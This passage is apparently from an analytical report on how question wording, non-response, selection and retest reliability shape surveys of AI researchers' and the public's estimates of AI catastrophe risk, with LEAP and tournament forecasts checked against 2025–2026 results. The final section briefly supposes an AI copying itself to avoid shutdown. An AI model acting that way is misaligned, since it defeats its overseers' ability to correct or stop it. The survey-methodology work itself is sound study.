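For the other question, respondents assumed that machines would one day master every task and divided 100% among possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with extinction as the example of an extremely bad one. The median for extremely bad effects was again 5%, but the mean was only 9.0%. This is surprising because assuming that such machines will exist should raise the figure, as should counting other terrible outcomes along with extinction. The format probably explains this,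 because it made people weigh extinction against good outcomes.

AI Impacts stresses the medians, which were 5% or 10% in all four versions, and concludes that the typical researcher puts at least a 5% chance on something like extinction. The medians support that claim well, but the means vary much more, from 9.0% to 19.4%, so any average P(doom) quoted for AI researchers depends on the wording of the question.

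Some changes of wording make little difference. The survey asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and one version of the definition included an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models, which might appeal to researchers who care about present harms. The average answers of the groups who saw each version differed by 0.03 standard deviations.

### One in fifty or one in thirty million

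The Forecasting Research Institute found the largest wording effect in this field. It surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament on existential risk, and their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey of the same sample, participants first read ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in a "1 in X" chance of extinction, and the median answer was 1 in 30 million.

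That is 600,000 times lower than 2%. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues are therefore right to describe the fall as nearly six orders of magnitude. The same pool of people answered both versions at different times, so this was not a split-sample experiment, but it is hard to explain such a large change by anything other than the wording.

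The institute changed both the examples and the form of the answer at once. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter blamed the form, because people are used to percentages for things like elections and to odds for things like lotteries. Another blamed the examples and suggested a test in which one group would see the same rare events written as percentages and another would see common events written as odds, such as rolling a five (1 in 6). Tiny answers from the first group would suggest that the examples are responsible, while tiny answers from the second would suggest that the form is.

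It matters a great deal whether experts would react in the same way. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect among experts, most of whom had views before the tournament, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect far smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If an odds format lowered the experts' figures by a factor of only a thousand, a median of 3% would become 1 in 33,000, and few people would quote it as a reason for alarm.

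AI Impacts doubts that the effect undermines its own figures. It argues that someone who believes the chance is 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would type 0% or 1%, not 5%. But the graduates' own median for extinction from any cause was 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million, which weakens this argument. A better argument is that many researchers gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if those were also attempts to write a tiny number. AI Impacts adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI give similar or slightly higher figures than those who haven't, although people who think the risk is high also have more reason to think about it. Nobody knows whether the low answers are closer to what people believe, because a list that includes lightning and presidents may lower answers just as a percentage scale raises them.

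### A share of votes reported as a probability

A question can also go wrong when researchers and respondents understand it differently. In the first survey of LEAP, its panel of AI experts, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It then asked the experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match. The average answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid progress. The institute reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, although the question had asked for a share of the panel.

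*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by a forum user called titotal, sets out why this was wrong. A share of votes is not a probability. For example, a candidate expected to win 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning the election.

Suppose a panellist thinks that rapid progress has a 20% chance. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 10% of the panel to choose "rapid" anyway. The average share she should expect is:

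0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10% = 26%

LEAP scores such answers by their squared error, which makes 26% her best answer. But she might instead give the single most likely share, 10%, or, if she reads the question too quickly, her own probability, 20%. The same belief can therefore produce at least three answers. People with different beliefs may also give the same answer. Someone who writes 50% may think that rapid progress is as likely as not and that everyone will recognise it if it happens, or may be sure of a mixed outcome that will split the panel evenly.

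*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* mentions a superforecaster who admitted misreading the question, and argues that many others probably did too, since the descriptions of the three scenarios take up more than three pages. The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. It also defended the design on the grounds that people may never agree on whether progress up to 2030 was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the institute can reward accurate forecasts. It pointed out, fairly, that its main findings rest on other questions as well. titotal proposes asking for the probability directly and then adding a question about the panel that can be scored.

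Respondents also disagreed about what the scenarios meant. One critic thought the slow scenario, which included robots that can make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes, was far too advanced to serve as the minimum. One of the report's authors replied that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already arrived.

### Headlines that seem to conflict

Two polls can seem to contradict each other when they ask about different things. Most of Guingrich and Graziano's American participants did not report worrying about an AI takeover, while the German public in Brauner and colleagues' survey leaned towards expecting a loss of control. However, the studies differ in country and in almost all of the question wording.

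It is easier to see what wording does when the people stay the same. In AI Impacts' survey, about 2,700 researchers divided 100% among good and bad outcomes. A journalist could draw any of these results from that one question:

| What the researchers' answers imply | Share of researchers |
|---|---|
| Good outcomes are more likely than bad ones | 68% |
| There is at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 58% |
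| There is at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome | 38% |
| There is at least a 25% chance of an extremely bad outcome | about 10% |

If a pollster had asked these researchers whether AI poses "a real risk" of catastrophe, a majority might have said yes, because a 5% chance of extinction is a real risk by most standards. Nearly all of them would presumably have said no if asked whether a catastrophe is "likely". A reader who saw only the two headlines could easily think that opinion had changed sharply between polls.

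The answer options also affect the result. In the survey, respondents chose the speed of AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower speed, 27% the current speed and 38% a faster one. A poll that offered only "faster" and "not faster" would therefore show a majority (62%) against acceleration, while one that offered only "slower" and "not slower" would show a majority (65%) against a slowdown.

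Even a trend over time can depend on how the question is worded. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% when researchers divided 100% among outcomes. On the direct question about extinction from AI advances, the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered the direct question in 2022, but a five-point fall on that question is still unlikely. Comparing differently worded polls from different years is therefore very little help in judging whether people have changed their minds.

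### Whether the questions take the danger for granted

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, has a more general objection to AI Impacts' survey. He was one of about 20,000 researchers it invited, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some questions told people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He thought almost any answer to these questions could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

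Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. AI Impacts adds that people have often assumed nobody who works in AI is worried, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. It also notes that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before reaching any mention of extinction.

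Part of the criticism is inconsistent with the survey's results. The question in which people were to assume very capable machines had the lowest mean answer of the four, below the direct questions, which did not include that assumption. Specifying how extinction would happen would not necessarily have lowered the figures either, since the version that named loss of control had the highest mean.

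It is harder to dismiss Dietterich's broader point that asking people about extinction again and again suggests to them that it is a serious possibility. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a few headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's ratings of it. When AI researchers named their greatest worry in their own words in University College London's survey, only 3.4% named existential risk. AI Impacts could test how much such suggestions matter by comparing the respondents who read about everyday risks first with those who read about extinction first.

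### Even and uneven shifts

All these experiments show that averages depend on wording. But dimensions and camps depend on the differences between people, and a change of wording can shift every answer without changing those differences. In the invented example below, four people estimate the chance of an AI takeover (the first number in each cell) and of a pandemic made with AI (the second).

| Person | Original wording | New wording lowers all answers tenfold | New wording lowers only Tara's answers, a hundredfold |
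|---|---|---|---|
| Quentin | 10%, 10% | 1%, 1% | 10%, 10% |
| Rosa | 10%, 1% | 1%, 0.1% | 10%, 1% |
| Stefan | 1%, 10% | 0.1%, 1% | 1%, 10% |
| Tara | 1%, 1% | 0.1%, 0.1% | 0.01%, 0.01% |
| Correlation of the log odds | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

When the new wording affects everyone equally, the average falls and the correlation stays at zero. When it affects only Tara, perhaps because she is the only one influenced by examples about lightning, the two risks seem closely related. A researcher who saw only the last column might report a general factor of doom, even if nobody's beliefs about AI or pandemics had changed.

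LEAP's question about the panel could have distorted only the averages, or the correlations as well. If every panellist expected 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" when progress was rapid, and 10% to choose it by mistake when it was not, each answer would be 10 percentage points plus 0.8 times the panellist's own probability of rapid progress. A probability of 20% would become 26%, and 80% would become 74%. This would make the averages wrong but leave every correlation with another question unchanged. If panellists trusted one another to different degrees, or if only some of them misread the question, the correlations would be wrong too.

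Uneven shifts are a serious problem for one of the better pieces of evidence that people have a general outlook on risk. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that forecasts in its tournament were highly correlated across topics, with participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tending to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. A general feeling of doom would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how people use small numbers. If some participants treat 1% as the smallest figure worth giving and others are willing to write 0.0001%, their answers on all rare disasters will be correlated. The college graduates' answers show how large such differences can be. Researchers could check for this by including a risk that humans don't cause, such as a large asteroid strike. If people's estimates for AI correlated with their estimates for asteroids almost as strongly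 as with those for pandemics, differences in how they use numbers would explain the pattern better than a feeling of doom.

The format of a question can also change how consistent people's answers are, which affects every correlation. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in their poster *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, gave 1,147 people forecasting questions on subjects such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. They used a fixed-value format and a fixed-probability format, much like the two in AI Impacts' survey, and scored each forecast for accuracy. Across sets of six questions, the scores had an average Cronbach's alpha of 0.67 with fixed probabilities and 0.36 with fixed values. If beliefs about AI behaved in the same way, a true correlation of 0.5 between two of them would appear as about 0.33 in the fixed-probability format and 0.18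 in the fixed-value format. That assumption is very uncertain, because the study measured accuracy rather than belief, and the poster's simulations suggest that part of the gap comes from the scoring.

The experiments on AI risk tested only for shifts in averages. In the split-sample experiments each person saw one version, so nobody can tell whether the new wording changed everyone's answers equally or changed a few people's answers a lot. None of the published results compares the correlations between versions. An even shift should leave the spread of the answers unchanged, and the standard deviations for the three direct extinction questions were similar enough to be consistent with that, at 23, 26 and 22 percentage points. But P(doom) answers are so skewed that two groups could have the same standard deviation and very different patterns of answers.

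Pooling the halves of a split sample without accounting for question format can create correlations. Everyone in AI Impacts' survey kept the same timeline format throughout, so the fixed-year half tended to give later dates for every milestone. Suppose two milestones are unrelated within each half, and the format shifts both by one within-half standard deviation. By the covariance formula for two equal groups, the format alone adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.25 to their covariance, and they correlate at 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 in the whole sample. Factor analyses of the timelines should therefore treat the two halves separately.

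The 2023 survey could also show how much the effect of wording varies between people, because nearly all its respondents answered both a direct question about extinction and the question about dividing 100% among outcomes. AI Impacts released its analysis code in December 2024. If the same people gave the high answers to both questions, the wording mostly shifted everyone's answers in the same direction, and the correlations between P(doom) and other beliefs probably hold under either wording. If many people were near the top on one question and near the bottom on the other, a single P(doom) figure would be too sensitive to wording to identify dimensions or camps.

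## Who answers, whether the answers last and whether they predict anything

Even a clear question gives a poor picture of expert opinion if only unusual experts answer it, or if they would answer differently next month. Answers that stay the same for years may still not predict what AI goes on to do.

### Who replies

Most of the experts whom researchers invite to these surveys never answer.

| Survey | People approached | People who answered | Response rate |
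|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 | about 15% |
| Field | 1,090 | 111 | about 10% |
| LEAP, first three surveys | 4,013 | 280 | 7% |
| University College London, 2024 | nearly 100,000 | 4,260 | 4% |

LEAP's recruitment rates are based on the lists that Murphy and colleagues drew up for four professions, and exclude people who joined in other ways. The rates ranged from 3.5% in industry to 11% in policy.

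AI Impacts regards a 15% response rate as typical or high for a survey of this kind. It cites Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for lists of over 20,000 people was around 10%. In 2022, reminders helped AI Impacts raise its response rate from 8–9% after the first invitations to about 17% after several reminders.

A higher rate improves the results less than one might expect. The error that non-response causes in a survey's average is:

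error = share who did not respond × (respondents' average − non-respondents' average)

A survey's response rate matters much less than whether people's views on AI affect their decision to answer. If respondents give an average P(doom) of 16% and the people who ignored the invitation would have given 12%, a survey with a 4% response rate overstates the true average by 0.96 × 4 = 3.8 points, and one with a 15% rate still overstates it by 3.4.

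AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. It wrote individually to every author it could reach from six publication venues and offered payment. LEAP looks for prominent experts and pays them $2,000 for a full year of monthly surveys. It also let invitees recommend others, which added 172 invitations and probably brought in some people who think alike.

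Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored AI Impacts' survey invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She told Scientific American that such a survey is likely to attract people who have less email to answer or are keen to be heard, and therefore more junior researchers. She also objected that the six venues did not include the main AI ethics conferences.

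LEAP's records allow a rough check of this idea on a different survey. Its respondents were slightly more junior than the experts it had set out to recruit, as Mitchell would expect. They averaged 37 years old with 12 years of experience, compared with 40 and 14 in the target group, and 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. The gap in outlook was larger, since 28% of respondents had ties to effective altruism, twice the share in the target group. This fits her point about people who want to be heard better than her point about seniority.

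AI Impacts' strongest evidence is about people who started its survey. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts also considered the worst case, in which the 5% who left early and the 5% who then skipped the direct extinction question were the least worried people in the sample. The true median would then be the answer at the 45th percentile, which is 5%, the same as the reported median.

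Drop-out is therefore not a serious problem, but about 85% of the people contacted never answered a question, and there is less evidence about them. Women were two thirds as likely as researchers in general to take part, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to take part, but those who did gave higher estimates of the risk, so more answers from this group would raise the survey's estimates. In 2024 AI Impacts asked non-respondents why they had not taken part. Only 12 replied, and two of them said their reasons included wanting to prevent harmful consequences of such research.

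A better test uses respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Worry about AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, yet their median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%, so an excess of worried respondents probably doesn't explain the headline figure. But one of the two answer options that define this group included the example "I can't remember thinking about this". If people who have barely considered the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may partly be the number people choose when they mean "unlikely, but possible".

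### How selection changes correlations

Biased recruitment can distort the correlations between beliefs even if it leaves the median unchanged. Suppose 5% of AI researchers are alarmed, 5% are dismissive and the rest are in the middle. The alarmed group averages two standard deviations above the middle group on each of two beliefs, one about alignment and one about governments, and the dismissive group averages two below. The two beliefs are uncorrelated within each group. The two outer groups then add 0.10 × 2 × 2 = 0.4 to the covariance and to each belief's variance, so the correlation among all researchers is 0.4 / 1.4 = 0.29.

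Now suppose the people in the outer groups care more about the subject and are three times as likely to answer a survey. They then make up 25% of the sample instead of 10%, so the covariance rises to 1 and the correlation to 1 / 2 = 0.50. The average and the median stay the same because the two groups balance each other, so a researcher couldn't detect the problem from those figures. A study that recruited only from the two ends, as the adversarial collaboration on AI risk did, would find a correlation of 4 / 5 = 0.80.

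Selection can also create a negative correlation. Suppose half of researchers expect AGI soon, half think it would be dangerous, and the two beliefs are unrelated. If 5% of those who hold neither belief answer the survey and 15% of everyone else does, the beliefs will correlate at −0.25 among respondents. Respondents who don't expect AGI soon will be more likely to think it dangerous than those who do, because people with neither belief are less likely to answer.

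LEAP's extra respondents with ties to effective altruism could have the first kind of effect. Their share is 28%, so the covariance formula for two groups weights any gap between them and other experts by 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.20, compared with 0.12 at their share of the target group. The same gap therefore adds about two thirds more to the covariance. Anyone calculating correlations from these data could correct for this with the weights that Murphy and colleagues applied to their medians. They did not use the weights when they tested for differences between groups, so their finding that the four professions hardly differ comes from the unweighted sample.

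### Whether the answers last

People who answer the same question differently a year later may have changed their minds, or they may have given a somewhat random answer both times. If a question is equally reliable on both occasions, then:

retest correlation = reliability × stability

Stability here is the correlation between people's true opinions on the two dates. A retest correlation of 0.6 could come from fixed opinions measured with error, or from changing opinions measured perfectly. Asking a third time can separate the two, because random error lowers all the correlations by the same factor, while real change builds up over time. If answers correlate at 0.6 between consecutive surveys and at 0.45 between the first and third, the reliability is 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.45 = 0.8, and the stability between consecutive surveys is 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This assumes that opinions drift and don't tend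 to return to where they started.

LEAP first repeated a question in its eighth survey. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, panellists assigned probabilities totalling 100% to the levels of impact that AI might have on society by 2040. The scale, from the writer Nate Silver, puts credit cards at level 7 (technology of the decade), electricity at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10. A person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities.

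The Forecasting Research Institute matched the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most participants (74%) stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

The rise in the averages is probably a real change of opinion, since random errors mostly cancel out in a group. Individual answers look noisier. About a quarter of participants moved by more than a full point, which is the distance between credit cards and electricity on the scale. If they had all been reacting to the same news about AI, few should have moved far down while others moved up. Some may have had good reasons for changing their answers, but random error would also produce movement in both directions.

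The 74% is the share of people whose answers stayed within one point, whereas a retest correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another. If everyone had raised their answer by two points, that share would be zero, but the correlation would be 1. How strongly 74% indicates reliability depends on how much people's answers differed in the first place. The table assumes that answers follow a bell curve and ignores the small rise in the average.

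| Standard deviation of people's expected levels | Retest correlation if 74% stay within one point |
|---|---|
| 0.63 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.61 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 |

In the first row, people's second answers are unrelated to their first. The two stay within a point of each other only because everyone's answers are close together. The institute's summary doesn't give the standard deviation, but the institute could calculate the correlation directly from the matched answers. Even that correlation might overstate the question's reliability, because people who stay on a panel for nine months may have steadier views than those who leave. The number of experts completing LEAP's surveys fell by 23% between the first survey and the second.

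AI Impacts found a median risk of at least 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. This shows that the group's answer is steady, but individuals may still have changed theirs. Murphy and colleagues mention two studies from 2022 that matched some respondents to their own earlier answers. Data like this could be used to calculate a retest correlation over several years.

Attitude scales for the public need the same test. The high alphas of the GAAIS and the AI Attitudes Inventory show only that people's answers to different items agree within one sitting. Someone who has just read an alarming article might give gloomy answers to every item, which would raise alpha, but score quite differently two weeks later. A retest after a few weeks would be suitable, since people would have forgotten their exact answers but few would have changed their minds.

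### Policies and careers

If a score measures a real belief about AI risk, it should help predict what people support and do. The results on policy are mixed. Beliefs about the off switch were associated with preferred timing for AGI in Field's survey, but groups with similar growth forecasts differed widely over a job guarantee in Karger and colleagues' study. Both studies compared survey answers with other survey answers. These can correlate because people tend to agree with statements or want to seem consistent, even if the answers are unconnected in their lives, so votes, donations and signatures would be stronger evidence.

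Careers look like a better criterion, since AI safety researchers are far more worried than other experts, though people may choose the work because they are worried or become worried because their colleagues are. LEAP's data can't distinguish these explanations, partly because LEAP counts anyone whose work focuses on existential risk as having ties to effective altruism, so it doesn't measure job and outlook separately for those people. To distinguish them, a researcher would have to ask doctoral students for their views before they chose a career, then find out several years later what they were doing.

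### LEAP's forecasts and what happened

Forecasts have an advantage over attitudes because events can show who was closer to the truth. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

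AI solved one of the problems within about a year. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a computer-checked proof about the equations that describe moving fluids. It shows that a fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November (Clay Mathematics Institute, *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026).

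LEAP's rule for settling the question is stricter than the question's headline wording. It requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found the solution, or that people found it with substantial help from AI. In the second case, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original, important and unlikely to exist without it. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), dated 11 September, described the problem as "apparently" settled and its process as "deliberately unhurried". So AI has done what the question asked about, but the question may take longer to resolve formally as yes.

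Many panellists who gave low figures pointed out that the institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, and thought this made 2027 almost impossible. But LEAP's rule requires a report of a solution, not a prize, so some of those low figures may have reflected the wait for a prize as much as the chance of a solution.

A single surprising outcome can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. But it can help compare forecasters, because someone who said 50% gave the outcome five times as much probability as someone who said 10%. The panel's forecasts for 2030 differed by at least that much, with the top quarter of experts giving at least 50% and the bottom quarter 10% or less.

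Panellists' reasons are harder to score. Many optimists relied on a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. They were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but OpenAI solved it first. Sceptics argued that AI could apply known techniques but could not supply the deep new ideas these problems need. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's system and a rival team using AI both relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The sceptics may have been partly right about how AI does mathematics but underestimated what it could achieve.

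LEAP also asked experts to forecast the highest score that any AI would reach by 2030 on Tiers 1–3 of FrontierMath, the easier part of a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert forecast 75%, and 23% of experts had a central forecast of at least 90%. In September 2026, more than four years before the deadline, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, the hardest part. This doesn't directly settle the question about Tiers 1–3, but a system that solves nearly all of the hardest problems would be expected to pass 75% on the easier ones.

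The eighth survey included a forecast about METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This passed the public's median and was within 18 minutes of the experts', with more than seven months left in the year. The survey stayed open for another three days, so some panellists could have seen the result before they answered.

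All three forecasts look too slow, but they are not independent failures, because faster AI progress than expected in 2026 would explain them all. Judging forecasts early also introduces a bias. A question about whether something will happen by 2027 can be answered yes in 2026 but can't be answered no until the deadline passes, so the first questions answered will tend to be those on which progress was fast.

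Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 gave higher forecasts for benchmarks, including FrontierMath. It argues that this link isn't inevitable, because someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI can expect high scores and still have long timelines. It says a crucial difference between the forecasters Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away, is how well they think benchmarks measure that progress.

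### The tournament's first accuracy results

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is a broader test, because its 169 participants forecast both short-run events and extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that were resolved first. Four of these are about tests of AI's abilities, and the table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

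| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Experts also overestimated the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by more than superforecasters did. In each case, the experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did. Their better forecasts on AI could therefore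 reflect a better understanding of AI, or a general optimism about technology that happened to be right about AI. The experts on AI and on climate were not necessarily the same people, which makes it hard to choose between these explanations.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. Yet superforecasters and experts disagreed sharply about the long run. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the tournament gives the median forecasts of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, as 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

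Among individuals, too, short-run accuracy had close to zero correlation with estimates of extinction and other long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. With 169 people, a correlation weaker than about 0.15 would probably go undetected, but a strong link is very unlikely. The tournament results so far therefore don't show that better forecasters are either more or less worried about these risks.

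A correlation would have been hard to interpret anyway. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who always expects the world to stay much as it is would score well on those questions and also give a low probability of extinction. That expectation is accurate in ordinary years, but the disagreement about AI is over whether the coming years will be like that.

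### Why speed is not a test of danger

People who expected fast progress in AI have been more accurate than those who expected slow progress, but that doesn't mean they are right about the risk. Suppose an observer initially gives equal probability to four views of AI. Under the two fast-progress views, a breakthrough such as the Navier–Stokes proof had a 50% chance of happening by now, compared with 10% under the two slow-progress views.

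| View of AI | Probability before the breakthrough | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and dangerous | 25% | 42% |
| Fast and safe | 25% | 42% |
| Slow and dangerous | 25% | 8% |
| Slow and safe | 25% | 8% |

The breakthrough makes the observer much more confident that progress is fast, but the probabilities of the two views in which AI is dangerous still add up to 50%. Under the fast views, a breakthrough was equally likely whether AI was dangerous or safe, so it can't favour one over the other.

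The result changes if the observer thinks that speed and danger go together. If they start with 40% each on "fast and dangerous" and "slow and safe", and 10% on each of the other two combinations, the same breakthrough raises their probability of danger from 50% to 70%. That rise depends entirely on the link they assumed. There are reasonable grounds for assuming one, such as having less time to prepare, and LEAP's experts expect a higher risk if progress is rapid. But someone who rejects those grounds can accept every result about the speed of AI and leave their P(doom) unchanged.

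The tournament's next results, due in 2030, won't fix this by themselves. One of its main AI questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. That is another question about speed. Testing beliefs about danger requires questions that people with the same timeline answer differently, such as whether an AI will copy itself to avoid shutdown, or whether a method for making AI safe will keep working on more capable systems.
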